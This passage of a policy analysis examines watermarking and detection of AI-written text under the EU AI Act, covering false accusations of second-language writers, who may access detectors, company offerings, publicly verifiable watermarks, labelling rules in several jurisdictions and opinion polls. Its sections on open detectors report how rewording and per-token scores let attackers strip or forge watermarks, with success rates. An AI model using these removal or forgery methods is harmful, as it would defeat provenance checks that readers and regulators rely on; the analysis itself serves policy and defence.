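This exposes a weakness in the policy cap. Suppose a panel sets the cap at 0.5%, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of native speakers and 4% of second-language writers. If second-language writers are a tenth of the students, the overall rate is 0.49% and the detector passes. The engineers have done what the panel asked, yet a second-language writer is 40 times as likely as a native-speaking classmate to be falsely accused. To prevent this, the panel would have to ask for a separate cap for each group, and it would probably think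 to do so only if an engineer or an affected student had explained the problem first.

Separate caps would also be hard to verify if they were strict. To show that a detector wrongly flags less than 0.5% of one group's essays, testers would need at least 600 essays that members of the group were known to have written without AI, and the detector would have to flag none of them. For a cap of 0.01%, they would need about 30,000. Researchers could probably collect 600 such essays from Polish speakers or autistic students, but collecting 30,000 would be very difficult, so a panel that wanted the stricter cap might have to rule out forensic detectors for serious accusations.

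## Who should be able to use the detector

Suppose a school flags a student's essay with a watermark detector that only approved organisations may use. The student thinks the result is wrong but can't run the test. A lower error rate would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't help a student already in one. So somebody has to decide who may use a detector, as well as how accurate it must be.

A provider has four main options: keep the detector to itself, let approved experts use it, check texts for anyone who asks online, or publish detection software that people run on their own computers.

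### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who can learn that AI was involved | Who risks a false accusation | What happens to the text people check | How well the watermark holds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider only | The company and anyone it tells | Few people, since outsiders can't run checks | The company sees it, if it agrees to check it at all | Best |
| Verified expert users | Schools, newsrooms, police, researchers and similar bodies | People whose writing those bodies check | It usually goes to the company | Well, since the company can suspend a user |
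| Query service open to all | Anyone online | Anyone whose writing somebody wants to test | It goes to the company, in much larger amounts | Somewhat less well |
| Detector anyone can run | Anyone, even if the company objects | The same people, with a greater risk from forged marks | It stays on the user's device | Worst, with today's watermarks |

Keeping the detector private prevents outsiders from misusing it, but readers then get little from the watermark. Gruber pointed out that only Anthropic could tell whether a text seemed to come from Claude. A company in that position could decline to check a text that embarrassed it, and nobody could confirm that it reported its results honestly.

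*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) addresses the honesty problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. The company could prove that it had run the detector correctly while keeping its key secret. This would not help a student whose essay matched the key by chance, because the proof would only confirm that the detector had flagged the essay.

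In the EU, providers can no longer mark their output without making detection available. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) conclude that doing so does not comply with Article 50(2) of the AI Act.

Giving access to verified experts mostly benefits institutions. Because the company knows who its users are, it can require them to learn what a result means and cut off a school that treats every flag as proof. But the text users check often belongs to someone else. A journalist who wants to check a leaked memo may have to send it to an AI company, which might put the source at risk.

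The EU Code requires providers to treat submitted text as sensitive, delete it immediately after the check, and use it only for detection, with a few exceptions such as preventing abuse. It also encourages them to work, where possible, from a derivative of the text that doesn't reveal its meaning. The journalist still has to trust the company to follow these rules.

Some people imagine that watermarking includes a query service open to everyone. In August, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the method in his newsletter, thezvi, as including an API "that lets anyone check for the watermark". With such a service, the nurse could check the translated letter for a mark before sending it, and the student could test the essay before handing it in. It would also make accusations easier, since someone with a grudge against a columnist could test every column in the archive and publicise only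 the one that the detector flagged.

Software that anyone can run solves the privacy problem. *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a university, journalist or court should be able to check a text without sending it back to the company that may have generated it. The company also couldn't refuse a request or see who was asking. But mistakes would be harder to correct. If the detector wrongly flagged too many second-language writers, the company could fix a query service for everyone at once, but old copies of the software would remain in use. With an ordinary watermark, the software would also contain the secret key, which would help people imitate or avoid the mark.

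### How much an open detector weakens the watermark

Researchers have long assumed that an open detector would make a watermark easy to defeat. Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland tested this assumption in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026). They compared attackers who had no detector, attackers who could get a yes-or-no answer from one, and attackers who could see a score for every token.

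Rewording removed the watermark from most texts even without access to a detector. Access to a detector that gave only yes-or-no answers raised the success rate of removal by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the watermark, while forgery still worked about 1% of the time or less. When the detector gave a score for every token, nearly all attempts to remove the watermark by rewording succeeded, as did up to 79% of forgeries.

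Security is therefore a good reason to withhold detailed scores, but a weak reason to refuse the public a simple answer. A company can reduce the remaining risk by limiting how many checks each person may run, as the EU Code encourages. Meta has signed the Code as a provider, so it has an interest in how much access the rules require, but these results support more openness than most companies now offer.

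The study also found that a detector that reports a precise statistical score for the whole text is about as useful to an attacker as one that scores every token. A school can decide more fairly if it knows how strong the evidence is, but the same information makes the watermark easier to defeat. The EU Code suggests tiered access to detailed results, mainly to avoid confusing the public. Tiers could also protect the watermark if experts saw the score and everyone else saw only a verdict. The company would then choose the score threshold for that verdict.

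### What Sub-measure 2.1.2 says

Sub-measure 2.1.2 of the EU Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, governs access to detectors. If the general public may encounter a system's output, it must be able to use the detector. A company may limit access to a smaller group only if effective safeguards keep the output within that group, as might happen with a tool for a firm's own staff.

Bare text is an exception. Providers may restrict watermark detectors for it to the extent that these are less reliable and robust and "may produce misleading or low-confidence results". They must still give access to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need". The Code's examples are:

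- market surveillance authorities, other regulators and law enforcement
- media organisations and fact-checkers
- trusted flaggers, which are bodies with official status under EU law for reporting illegal content
- independent researchers, and educational and research organisations
- civil society organisations

These groups can run unlimited checks for free. Detection is normally free for other permitted users too, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge those who submit very many requests if its detector is expensive to run.

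The words "to the extent that" limit the exception. Detectors are much more reliable on longer texts. In the example of the 10,000 essays, a detector that performed poorly at 200 tokens made very few mistakes of either kind at 1,000. A provider could therefore open its detector to everyone for long texts and restrict it only for short ones. People might still misread a negative result on a long text that someone had reworded, but that mistake would not lead to a false accusation. The Code permits this arrangement but doesn't require it, and none of the three best-known providers has announced one.

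Any restriction must also be temporary, lasting only until more reliable and robust detectors become the state of the art. The Code gives no date or error rate for this, so a provider can keep its detector closed until an authority challenges its view that this point hasn't been reached. Outsiders would struggle to help the authority, because they can't measure a detector's reliability without using it and companies don't have to publish their test results.

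### Why a school may see a result that a student may not

The exception is based partly on the technical premise that watermark detectors for bare text are less reliable than other detectors, which engineers can test. It also depends on a judgement that police officers and schools should be allowed to see uncertain results while the people they accuse should not. Measuring reliability can't settle whether that judgement is right, because a result is equally uncertain whoever sees it.

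Defenders of the restriction can point out that a fact-checking organisation, unlike most people, probably handles doubtful evidence every day. Fewer users also run fewer checks, so there are fewer false alarms. And a regulator needs the detectors to enforce the law.

These arguments work well for researchers and regulators, but less well for schools and the police. The Code lists schools without requiring their teachers to know any statistics. It calls for "appropriate access controls and safeguards" but lets the provider decide what they are. Schools and the police can also do far more harm with a mistaken result than a curious reader can, because they can expel or arrest someone. If the worry is that misleading results will hurt people, it is odd to give them access while restricting the curious reader.

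Closing the detector doesn't prevent amateur accusations either, because anyone can paste a text into a commercial forensic detector. The Code has no control over such a tool unless its maker has signed, and signatories that offer forensic detection may restrict access to it in the same way. Bontcheva and colleagues considered forensic detection too immature to meet the Act's requirements, so the public is left with the kind of tool that the drafters trusted less.

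The Code does not clearly cover a student falsely accused of using AI to write an essay. Its general rule on detection covers people who use the AI system, people exposed to its output, businesses, and "other legitimate parties" such as researchers. The student neither used the system nor was exposed to its output. The student has a legitimate need to check the result but is probably not an expert, so a provider could refuse access without breaking the rules.

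Under the Code, detector users must be able to download a digitally signed result that includes the time, the detector's identity and a hash of the text (a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a word). With this file, the student could confirm that the school had tested the right essay and had not invented the result. But the Code doesn't require the school to ask for the file or share it.

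The student could also ask a newspaper or civil society group to repeat the test, if one is willing. Anyone affected by a breach of the EU's AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, but a school that misreads a detector's result may not have breached the Act.

A better rule would base access on what someone has at stake. Providers could require schools and employers to give an accused person the signed result, the detector's error rate for texts of that length, and an independent repeat of the test on request. This would add few users and reveal little about the watermark. A repeat test on the same text would usually give the same answer, so an accused student would also benefit from testing older essays that nobody suspects. If the detector flagged those too, the school would have good reason to doubt the detector.

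### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer

In December 2026 all three companies give the public more access for files than for text.

| Company | Text | Images and other files |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private preview for eligible organisations and some business customers | Public checker for Claude's content credentials |
| Google | No public tool | Public checks of images, video and audio in the Gemini app |
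| OpenAI | No public tool, but researchers and expert organisations can apply for access | Public checks of images and audio |

Anthropic follows the Code's list closely in deciding who may join its private preview. Organisations apply through an online form. Anthropic plans to widen access over time but gives no dates. The editor at the local news site could probably qualify as media, and the student's school as an educational organisation, but the student and the nurse could not apply as private individuals.

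Anthropic's public file checker, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, is a more private arrangement because it runs in the user's browser and the file never leaves the device. It can work this way because anyone can verify a content credential without a secret. The tool does not check text, and its page directs people who want to do that to the private preview.

Google has been slower with text detection. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a staff member wrote that Google Cloud's detection service handles only images so far and is open only to early users. Google is working on a version for text but hasn't said when it will be ready. Its open-source text detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Developers had asked how market surveillance authorities could check text from Gemini, but the staff member didn't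 give them a way to do it. Google may have private arrangements with authorities, but a fact-checker couldn't learn from the thread where to apply for access.

Google first offered detection for other media to experts, then to the public. It opened its *SynthID Detector* to early testers, with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) reports that this dashboard is still for early testers and journalists who verify content, but that anyone can now upload an image or video to Gemini and ask whether AI made it. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that Google also planned to bring these checks to its search engine and Chrome.

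OpenAI lets anyone upload an image or audio file to its verification page, which shows whether the file contains one of the company's marks but not who made the file. OpenAI also offers customers an API for the same purpose. For text, OpenAI announced in October that researchers and expert organisations could apply to use its watermark detector.

### Watermarks that anyone can verify

Much of this dispute would disappear if people could check a watermark without being able to forge it. Digital signatures already work this way for files. The signer uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key, which doesn't help them forge one.

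Fu and colleagues distinguish public detection, in which anyone can run the check, from public verifiability, which also requires that only the authorised company can create a valid mark. Public verifiability is much harder to achieve in text. One approach hides a digital signature in the model's word choices, but it has two drawbacks.

The first drawback is that a signature needs a long text. A common type is 512 bits long, so even if every token could carry one bit, the text would need 512 tokens, or nearly 400 words. In practice it would need more, because context dictates many of the words. But the EU Code requires a watermark in bare text from just over 200 tokens. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) sets a minimum amount of marked text that must survive for verification to work, because this cannot be guaranteed for arbitrarily short passages.

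Signature-based watermarks are also less durable. An ordinary watermark detector adds up many weak clues, so it can still reach a result after losing some of them. A signature normally has to be recovered exactly, so a few changed words can spoil it. Designers can repeat the signature or add error correction, but both need more text. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

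DHMark is designed to avoid the need for exact recovery. The AI company publishes a registry of short records it has signed. Each token the model writes counts as a weak "vote" that tends to agree with one of these records. A checker uses public information to count the votes and see whether they support a signed record. Since no single vote matters much, the mark can survive some editing.

Fu and colleagues tested a prototype with 30 prompts per condition. It recognised at least 29 of the 30 marked texts under each of eight kinds of editing and reuse, and it accepted none of the unmarked texts. These results are promising, but the sample is small. With no false alarms in 30 texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%, which would be far too high for accusing anyone. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that if anyone can compute the votes, someone could imitate the mark for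 a record that the company has already signed, so letting people check for the mark still gives them some ability to forge it.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that uses two ordinary secret keys. Software picks one of the keys at random for each token the model writes. The company publishes one key and keeps the other secret. Anyone can then check half of the signal, and if somebody tampers with that half, the company can often tell because the two halves no longer match.

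The simplified watermark from the essay example shows roughly how much a second key weakens detection. With one key, 60% of tokens in a marked text are green. With two, the public can detect the effect in only half the tokens, so the green share falls to 55%. That halves the excess over chance, so the public needs four times as much text for the same certainty, 800 tokens instead of 200. At 200 tokens and a 1% false positive rate, the public detector would catch about 18% of marked texts, compared with 69% with one key. Even the company would catch only a little over a third, because it wouldn't know which key had influenced which token.

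These percentages describe a hypothetical watermark, but the experiments show the same pattern. For one type of watermark, rewording texts without using a detector removed the mark from 82% of them with two keys and 70% with one.

Splitting the key doesn't fully protect people from forged marks either. Attackers who could see detailed public scores almost always fooled the public detector by editing individual words. The company's private test caught most of these forgeries, but when attackers planned for that test, up to about 45% got past it. Someone accused because of a forged mark would have to ask the company to run the private test, so the company would again make the final decision.

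### Making detectors work together by February

The Code's signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can do this through a common access method, a signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable. Freshfields notes that this duty is stricter in the final Code than in earlier drafts.

Fact-checkers need the change because they now have to upload an image to each AI company's system in turn, according to IPTC. Sharing a watermarking technique isn't enough to solve this for text. Massin (2026) reports in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has worked on SynthID with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI, but Anthropic points out that each company still has its own key.

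The four options also differ in who can use the detector and who sees the submitted text. A common access method could send the journalist's leaked memo to dozens of companies, although under the Code signatories should avoid unnecessary queries when they can read a signpost. This method also leaves open who may submit text. None of the options requires one company to accept experts whom another has approved, so a fact-checker might have to apply separately to each of the 103 organisations that have signed as providers. A shared detector could reduce this to a single application if its members agreed on criteria.

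A signpost would protect the memo better, because the journalist would contact only one company. But anyone can read a signpost, so one that points to Anthropic's detector would give any reader evidence that Claude was involved, even if the detector is closed to the public. A signpost for bare text would therefore undo some of the restriction that Sub-measure 2.1.2 allows. It would also have to be encoded in the same limited choice of words as the watermark, and a short text may not have room for both.

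The second draft of the Code required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, according to Freshfields, but the final Code made this one of several options. Whichever option companies choose, they must not weaken their other watermarks and must include safeguards against misuse.

Detectors also have to remain available. A signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still read old marks. If it stops offering detection, for instance because it closes, it must give the tool to the authorities. The public would then lose access to any detector that had been open to it.

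### Whether readers must look for the information themselves

Article 50(5) requires people to receive the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". Most readers would think they were first exposed to the article about lead when it appeared on their screen. They can't see a watermark at that moment, so it is unclear whether a watermark and a separate detector can satisfy this part of the law.

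The European Commission reasons in its guidelines that, for machine-readable marks, the information people must receive is the detector's result. It therefore treats first exposure as the moment when people are "willing to verify the origin of a specific piece of content" and open the detector.

This reading makes sense because a chatbot company can't control where an editor pastes a paragraph, so it can't place a notice beside it on the news site. If Article 50(2) required a visible notice on all AI text, it would also make the labelling duty in Article 50(4) almost pointless. Legislators limited that duty to certain published texts and exempted those that someone had properly reviewed. They are unlikely to have cancelled those limits through a rule about timing.

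But this reading gives "exposure" a strange meaning. A deadline normally protects people who do nothing, but under this reading it never arrives for readers who don't think to check. Those readers are the most likely to be misled, since people who suspect that AI wrote a text are already wary.

Parts of the guidelines are also hard to reconcile with each other. The general section on Article 50(5) covers marked output as well as labelled text, and it defines exposure as any moment when someone is reasonably likely to encounter the output and perceive the disclosure. Under that section, information is not clear if people can easily overlook it, for example because it is under several layers of menus. A detector on another company's website is even harder to find. The Commission could plausibly answer that the general section describes how to present a result once someone asks for one, and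 that the specific passage on detectors should take priority, but neither point is in the text.

Closed detectors create a more serious problem, even if the Commission's reading is right. A reader of the lead article may be willing to check it but have no access to Claude's text detector, so the moment the Commission describes cannot occur for that reader. Elsewhere, the guidelines require detection to be available to everyone who may be exposed to the content. They treat companies' own detectors as a temporary solution until there is a secure, shared one that people can run on their own devices. Yet the EU Code lets providers turn most readers away, and the Commission has judged the Code adequate.

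Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission has the better argument against requiring a visible notice on all AI text, but its argument that a detector informs readers who can't use it is much weaker.

Browsers and social media platforms could run the checks automatically and show the result beside the text. The Code encourages providers to make detectors available inside such services, and Google's plans for Chrome suggest that this is practical for images. Doing this for text would satisfy either reading of Article 50(5), but it would also show uncertain results to people who hadn't asked for them. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who read 50 human-written articles a day would see a false AI notice about every two days.

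## Which texts should be disclosed

Access to a detector helps a reader only if the text carries a mark. European law requires a mark on nearly everything longer than 200 tokens that a chatbot writes. It separately requires a label on a small part of what people publish, so most marked text never needs a label.

Marking covers more text than labelling for a practical reason. When a chatbot writes 300 words about vaccines, its provider can't know whether they will end up in a private note, a school exercise or a newspaper, so the provider has to mark the text in every case. Only the person who publishes the words knows who will read them. The reason doesn't explain how narrow labelling should be.

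### What each duty leaves out

The European Commission's guidelines exclude several kinds of output from marking, including image captions, source code, messages between machines and some technical documents that stay inside a company. The AI Act also makes exceptions for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Under the guidelines, these exceptions cover correcting grammar but not summarising a text or rewriting it so that its style, structure and meaning change. If a chatbot does both kinds of work, only the minor edits are exempt.

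A text needs a label only if it passes three tests in the guidelines:

- Someone has published it, meaning that a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay.
- It aims to inform the public by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts.
- It concerns a matter of public interest, such as politics, public services, justice, health, the environment or consumer safety. Economic, scientific and cultural developments also count if they are a relevant subject of public debate.

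The last test could cover a lot of business writing. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* advises companies that ordinary marketing and messages to individual clients don't automatically count, but public reports and commentary on health, consumer safety or the economy deserve a closer look.

Even a text that passes all three tests needs no label if it qualifies for the editorial exemption.

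### Six texts under the rules

The table below assumes that each writer used Claude, that nobody reworded the result, and that each text is well over 200 tokens long.

| Text | Would a detector find a watermark? | Does EU law require a label? | What might a reader think is owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summary that nobody reviewed | Probably | Yes | A warning that nobody checked it |
| The same summary, checked by an editor | Probably | No | Correct facts, and for some readers its origin |
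| Student's essay that AI proofread | Probably not | No | Usually nothing |
| Company press release that AI translated | Probably | Depends on the subject and on review | An accurate translation |
| Private letter of condolence that AI wrote | Probably | No | An admission that AI wrote it |
| Novel that AI wrote | Almost certainly | No | Readers disagree |

The news summary is close to one of the Commission's examples, an AI summary of a journalist's article about a town council's decision. Once someone has checked the facts, the summary doesn't need a label, but it still needs a watermark. If the editor approves the summary and then asks Claude to rewrite it for a different audience, the new version needs a label unless someone reviews it too.

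The guidelines treat homework as personal use, so the student would need no label even if Claude had written the whole essay. A school can set stricter rules. Most teachers probably don't mind a chatbot correcting commas in a history essay, but a language teacher grading the grammar has good reason to object.

The press release is the hardest case. The guidelines list AI translation among the minor alterations that providers don't have to mark. Anthropic marks translations anyway, because Claude chooses every word. Communications teams could therefore find what Axios calls an AI signature on translated press releases that their own staff drafted.

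Whether the translation needs a label depends first on whether its subject is a matter of public interest. A press release praising a new kettle is advertising, while one recalling the kettle as a fire hazard concerns consumer safety. It also depends on whether a translation counts as AI-generated text. The guidelines give a translated article as an example of text that needs no label because a person reviewed it, which suggests that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest does need one. On that reading, the same translation changes the text too little to trigger the provider's duty but enough to trigger the publisher's.

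The letter of condolence needs no label because it wasn't published. But its recipient may feel more deceived than any reader of the council summary, because the letter matters mainly as a sign that the sender took the trouble to write it. The watermark would survive if the sender copied the letter out by hand, but the recipient has no access to the detector.

The novel gives the detector more evidence than any of the other texts. The Commission says the labelling duty does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels, but does cover a self-published AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed. The Act still requires a discreet notice, for instance in the credits, when a film drama includes a realistic deepfake of a real person, but requires none for a novel written entirely by AI.

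In these cases the law protects citizens who might act on unchecked information. It gives much less weight to a reader's wish to know whether a person wrote the text, a wish that matters most for the letter and the novel. Legislators could reasonably have decided that the state should not regulate condolences, but that decision is about the limits of law and does not depend on how reliable watermarks are.

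### What engineers can measure

Engineers can work out how much AI involvement a detector can detect. In the simplified watermark used earlier, 60% of the tokens that a chatbot chooses are green, compared with 50% of anyone else's. Suppose that Claude changes 30 tokens while proofreading an essay of 1,000. Those changes add about 3 green tokens to an expected 500, while chance typically moves the count by about 16. With a false positive rate of 1%, Claude would have to choose about 370 of the 1,000 tokens for the detector to have a 50% chance of flagging the essay.

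By the same arithmetic, a rule requiring a label whenever AI chose more than half the words would be hard to apply to short texts. The EU Code by Bontcheva and colleagues lets detectors report what proportion of a text AI generated. But for a 1,000-token essay with this watermark, the estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so an essay that was exactly half AI could be estimated at anywhere from 19% to 81%. For a novel of 100,000 tokens, the margin falls to about 3 points. A stronger watermark would narrow both margins, but a legislature that wanted a 50% rule for school essays or news articles would first need an engineer's advice on whether the proportion could be measured accurately enough.

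Even a perfect estimate would measure only who chose the words, so it couldn't distinguish writing from heavy editing or translation. A columnist who took an argument from Claude and wrote it up without help would score zero. Monash Lens describes a person who contributes almost nothing but passes the test by having Claude write a text and then swapping in enough synonyms to remove the watermark.

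The Commission's criterion for disclosure is whether the AI changed a text's meaning, style or intent, while watermark detection depends on how many words the AI picked. The two often agree, but they give opposite results for a translation in which the AI picks every word and keeps the meaning, style and intent. A better detector would not remove this disagreement.

### The categories that the drafters dropped

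The first draft of the EU Code was meant to show readers how much AI had contributed. Ashurst explains that it would have required publishers to sort the content they had to label into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content, such as an AI-generated article on a matter of public interest, was produced without any authentic human-written input. "AI-assisted" content combined human and AI work. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* gives removing an object from a photo and applying a beauty filter as examples of AI-assisted content.

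The categories would have been awkward for text. AI wrote every sentence of the council summary, but under a strict reading it is only "AI-assisted" because its input, a journalist's article, was written by a human. An article that Claude produced from a one-line request would be "fully AI-generated". A reader who saw both labels might wrongly conclude that a person had written part of the summary.

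The second draft dropped the categories in March 2026, a change the European Commission presented as part of a more flexible and practical approach. Bontcheva and colleagues probably also dropped them because Article 50(4) requires disclosure without distinguishing degrees of AI involvement, and because they were making anything beyond the Act voluntary. They had left the scope of key definitions and exceptions to the Commission's guidelines. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that sorting content would have been a significant continuing burden for publishers.

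These reasons of law and convenience don't show that readers are indifferent to the distinction, and later evidence suggested that they find it useful. Before the final Code appeared, the Commission's AI Office tested icon designs on people in several member states. They noticed and understood an icon better when it included a clear word such as "modified". Two of the final Code's three icons therefore read "AI generated" and "AI modified". The distinction has returned, but publishers don't have to use either icon.

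*What Counts as AI-Generated?* raised the question of when the duty to disclose begins. The guidelines have since partly answered it by exempting minor "stylistic polishing" but not changes to meaning, style or intent. Someone must still judge, for each text, whether an edit is minor polishing or a change of style. Garina expected some legal uncertainty to last until authorities began enforcing the rules.

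### Where China, South Korea and California drew the line

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require chatbots and AI writing tools to put a visible notice in their text or in the interface around it. Files must also carry hidden metadata. People who post AI-generated content online have to declare it, and platforms must add a notice if they find the metadata, receive a declaration or detect other signs of AI. A user may ask a provider for text without the visible notice, but the provider must first explain that the user will be responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

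The Chinese measures contain no exemption for editorial review. A newspaper that posts an AI-written summary of a council decision on a social media platform has to declare that the text is AI-generated, even if an editor has carefully checked the facts. A novelist who posts AI-written chapters has to do the same.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to indicate that its output, including text, is AI-generated. The duty falls on companies that supply AI products and services, not on people who use them. A newspaper that writes its articles with another company's chatbot therefore has no duty to label them, whether or not an editor reviews them. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

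California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems create, to offer users a visible disclosure, and to supply a free public detection tool. The bill introduced in 2024 also covered text, but legislators removed text from the bill before passing it. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the day the European duties began.

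| Jurisdiction | Start date | Is text covered? | Who has to act? | Does editorial review remove the need for a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026 | Yes | Providers mark and publishers label | Yes |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Providers, platforms and people who post | No |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Yes | Companies that offer AI | Publishers who only use AI have no duty |
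| California | 2 August 2026 | No | Large providers | Does not arise |

All four sets of legislators had access to much the same technology, so technology alone can't explain why an editor's check removes the need for a label in Europe but not in China. It may do more to explain why California's legislators left out text, which is harder to mark than images. But the EU faced the same difficulty and responded by accepting less reliable watermarks and restricting who could use the detectors. The technical problem ruled out some options, but legislators still had several to choose from.

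The differences between these rules don't show that any of them reflects what the public wanted. China's government wants to trace what people post for its own reasons, and American legislators have to consider constitutional limits on compelled speech. In each place, officials and companies had far more influence over the details than ordinary readers did.

One jurisdiction's choice can also affect text in others, as with Claude's worldwide watermark. The labelling duty has a narrower reach, since a Californian publisher must label text under EU rules only if it foresees readers in the EU.

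### Whether an editor's check should remove the label

The editorial exemption determines how much AI-written news will be labelled for European readers. Its defenders argue that although a chatbot may invent a quotation or misreport a vote, readers have the same protection as with any other article if an editor has checked the facts and the newspaper is legally responsible for them.

The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check AI-written articles. If an article needed a label even after an editor had read it, paying the editor would not help a publisher avoid the label. Without the exemption, officials would also have to find out how reporters had written particular stories, which is a risky power to give a government over the press.

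In *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen*, the Swedish and Norwegian journalists' unions, SJF and NJ (2026), objected to a proposal that publishers claiming the exemption should document their procedures for human review, calling it a direct interference with editorial freedom. The final Code lets media companies that already follow recognised editorial standards rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must name a responsible person and describe the staff and methods they use for review, but don't have to record individual checks.

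The best argument against the exemption comes from the Code itself. According to one of its recitals, labels are meant to inform people of content's "artificial origin", not to tell them whether it is trustworthy. Checking an article makes it more trustworthy but doesn't change its origin. If readers have a right to know that AI wrote something, an editor's approval doesn't satisfy that right. A subscriber who pays for a newspaper to support reporters might care a great deal about this, even if every fact in the paper is correct.

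Defenders can answer that the Act has wider aims than the recital suggests, since the guidelines also mention preventing deception and misinformation. That is a fair reading of the law, but even on that reading the label works mainly as a warning about unchecked text. The letters "AI" don't convey this. A reader who sees them on one article may assume that a person wrote the unlabelled article beside it, when AI may have written that one too and an editor checked it.

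The exemption is also hard to police. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* distinguishes human review, where responsibility often stays inside the organisation, from editorial control, where someone takes legal responsibility for what appears. The guidelines avoid a loophole by requiring an editorially responsible person in both cases and making fact-checking the minimum. But if a website publishes 200 AI-written articles a day and employs two editors who each work eight hours, they have less than five minutes for each article, which is too little to check many facts. An authority could notice this from the staffing description that the Code requires from some signatories, but it would have no record of what the editors did with any particular article.

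Requiring such a record would make false claims of review riskier. It need not reveal a reporter's sources, since it might include only the reviewer's name, the time and the facts checked. The journalists' unions would probably still object, and small publishers would bear most of the cost. The record also wouldn't help subscribers who want to know whether a person wrote the article. A publisher could tell them in a short note at the end, such as "Drafted with AI and checked by an editor", without implying that nobody had read the text.

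## What people say they want in polls and deliberations

EU law lets a publisher leave an AI-written article unlabelled if an editor has checked it and someone takes legal responsibility for it. In February 2026 YouGov asked 2,014 British adults when journalists should disclose their use of AI, and 80% wanted disclosure even with an editor involved. For an article published without a human editor, the figure was 91%.

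One reason may be that people doubt the checking happens. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, an average of only 33% of respondents thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The UK figure was 25%.

Few other polls address one of the choices behind the rules as directly as YouGov's, but its result doesn't prove that the exemption is a mistake. Britain is outside the EU, and YouGov asked what journalists should do, not what a regulator should fine them for.

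### Four polls and what they asked

In a larger poll in the United States, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people how important it was to them to be able to tell whether pictures, video and text were made by artificial intelligence or by people. 46% said it was extremely important, and another 30% said it was very important.

The American firm Verasight asked about disclosure more directly in two polls. *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* (2025) reports on a question about requiring labels for "content", and *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports on one about election campaigns.

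| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Being able to tell AI work from human work in pictures, video and text | 76% extremely or very important |
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Required labels on content that AI generated or heavily modified | 71% in favour, 6% against |
| YouGov, 19–20 February 2026 | 2,014 British adults | Journalists disclosing AI use, task by task | 49% to 91% in favour |
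| Verasight, 13–18 May 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Campaigns disclosing AI use in their messages | 74% always, 4% never |

Support for disclosure is high in all four polls, and Verasight, which measured outright opposition, found very little. This consistency is unlikely to be an accident of wording. But the polls support a narrower conclusion than some reports suggest. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported that 76% of people in Pew's poll wanted AI content labelled, although Pew didn't ask about labels. Someone who thinks it very important to recognise AI text might prefer a label, a public detector, or better teaching in schools.

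Of the four polls, only YouGov's asked about written articles separately from pictures. People who told Pew or Verasight that they cared about AI "content" may have been thinking of faked videos, and the results don't show how many were. Other pollsters have asked related questions. Gallup asked Americans about AI in advertising, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that only 20% of Americans think it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

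Small differences in wording and scoring can also produce large differences in headline figures. Pew put the share of Americans who are confident that they can tell AI work from human work at 12%, counting only those who were extremely or very confident. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* (2025), based on a poll taken less than two months later, put it at 57%, but also counted those who were somewhat confident. Including that group would have raised Pew's figure to 47%. When YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025) asked Americans about text alone, 40% thought they could detect AI writing very or somewhat well, and 20% weren't sure.

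### Which texts and which kinds of help

YouGov's British poll went through a journalist's tasks one at a time. These are the results for written work:

| What AI did | Share who want disclosure |
|---|---|
| News article or opinion piece with no human editor | 91% |
| Opinion piece with a human editor | 82% |
| News article with a human editor | 80% |
| Article summaries | 71% |
| Ideas for articles | 60% |
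| Proofreading | 49% |

The order matches the EU rules fairly well, since in both, unedited articles are the clearest case for disclosure and proofreading is the weakest. But respondents wanted disclosure in cases where the law doesn't require it. Six in ten wanted to know if a chatbot had suggested the idea for an article, which no detector could find any trace of. Even for proofreading, a small majority may favour disclosure, given the margin of error of 2 points.

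People may want AI use disclosed even when they are comfortable with it. In the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 55% of respondents were comfortable with journalists using AI to correct spelling and grammar and 53% with using it to translate, compared with 30% for rewriting an article for different audiences.

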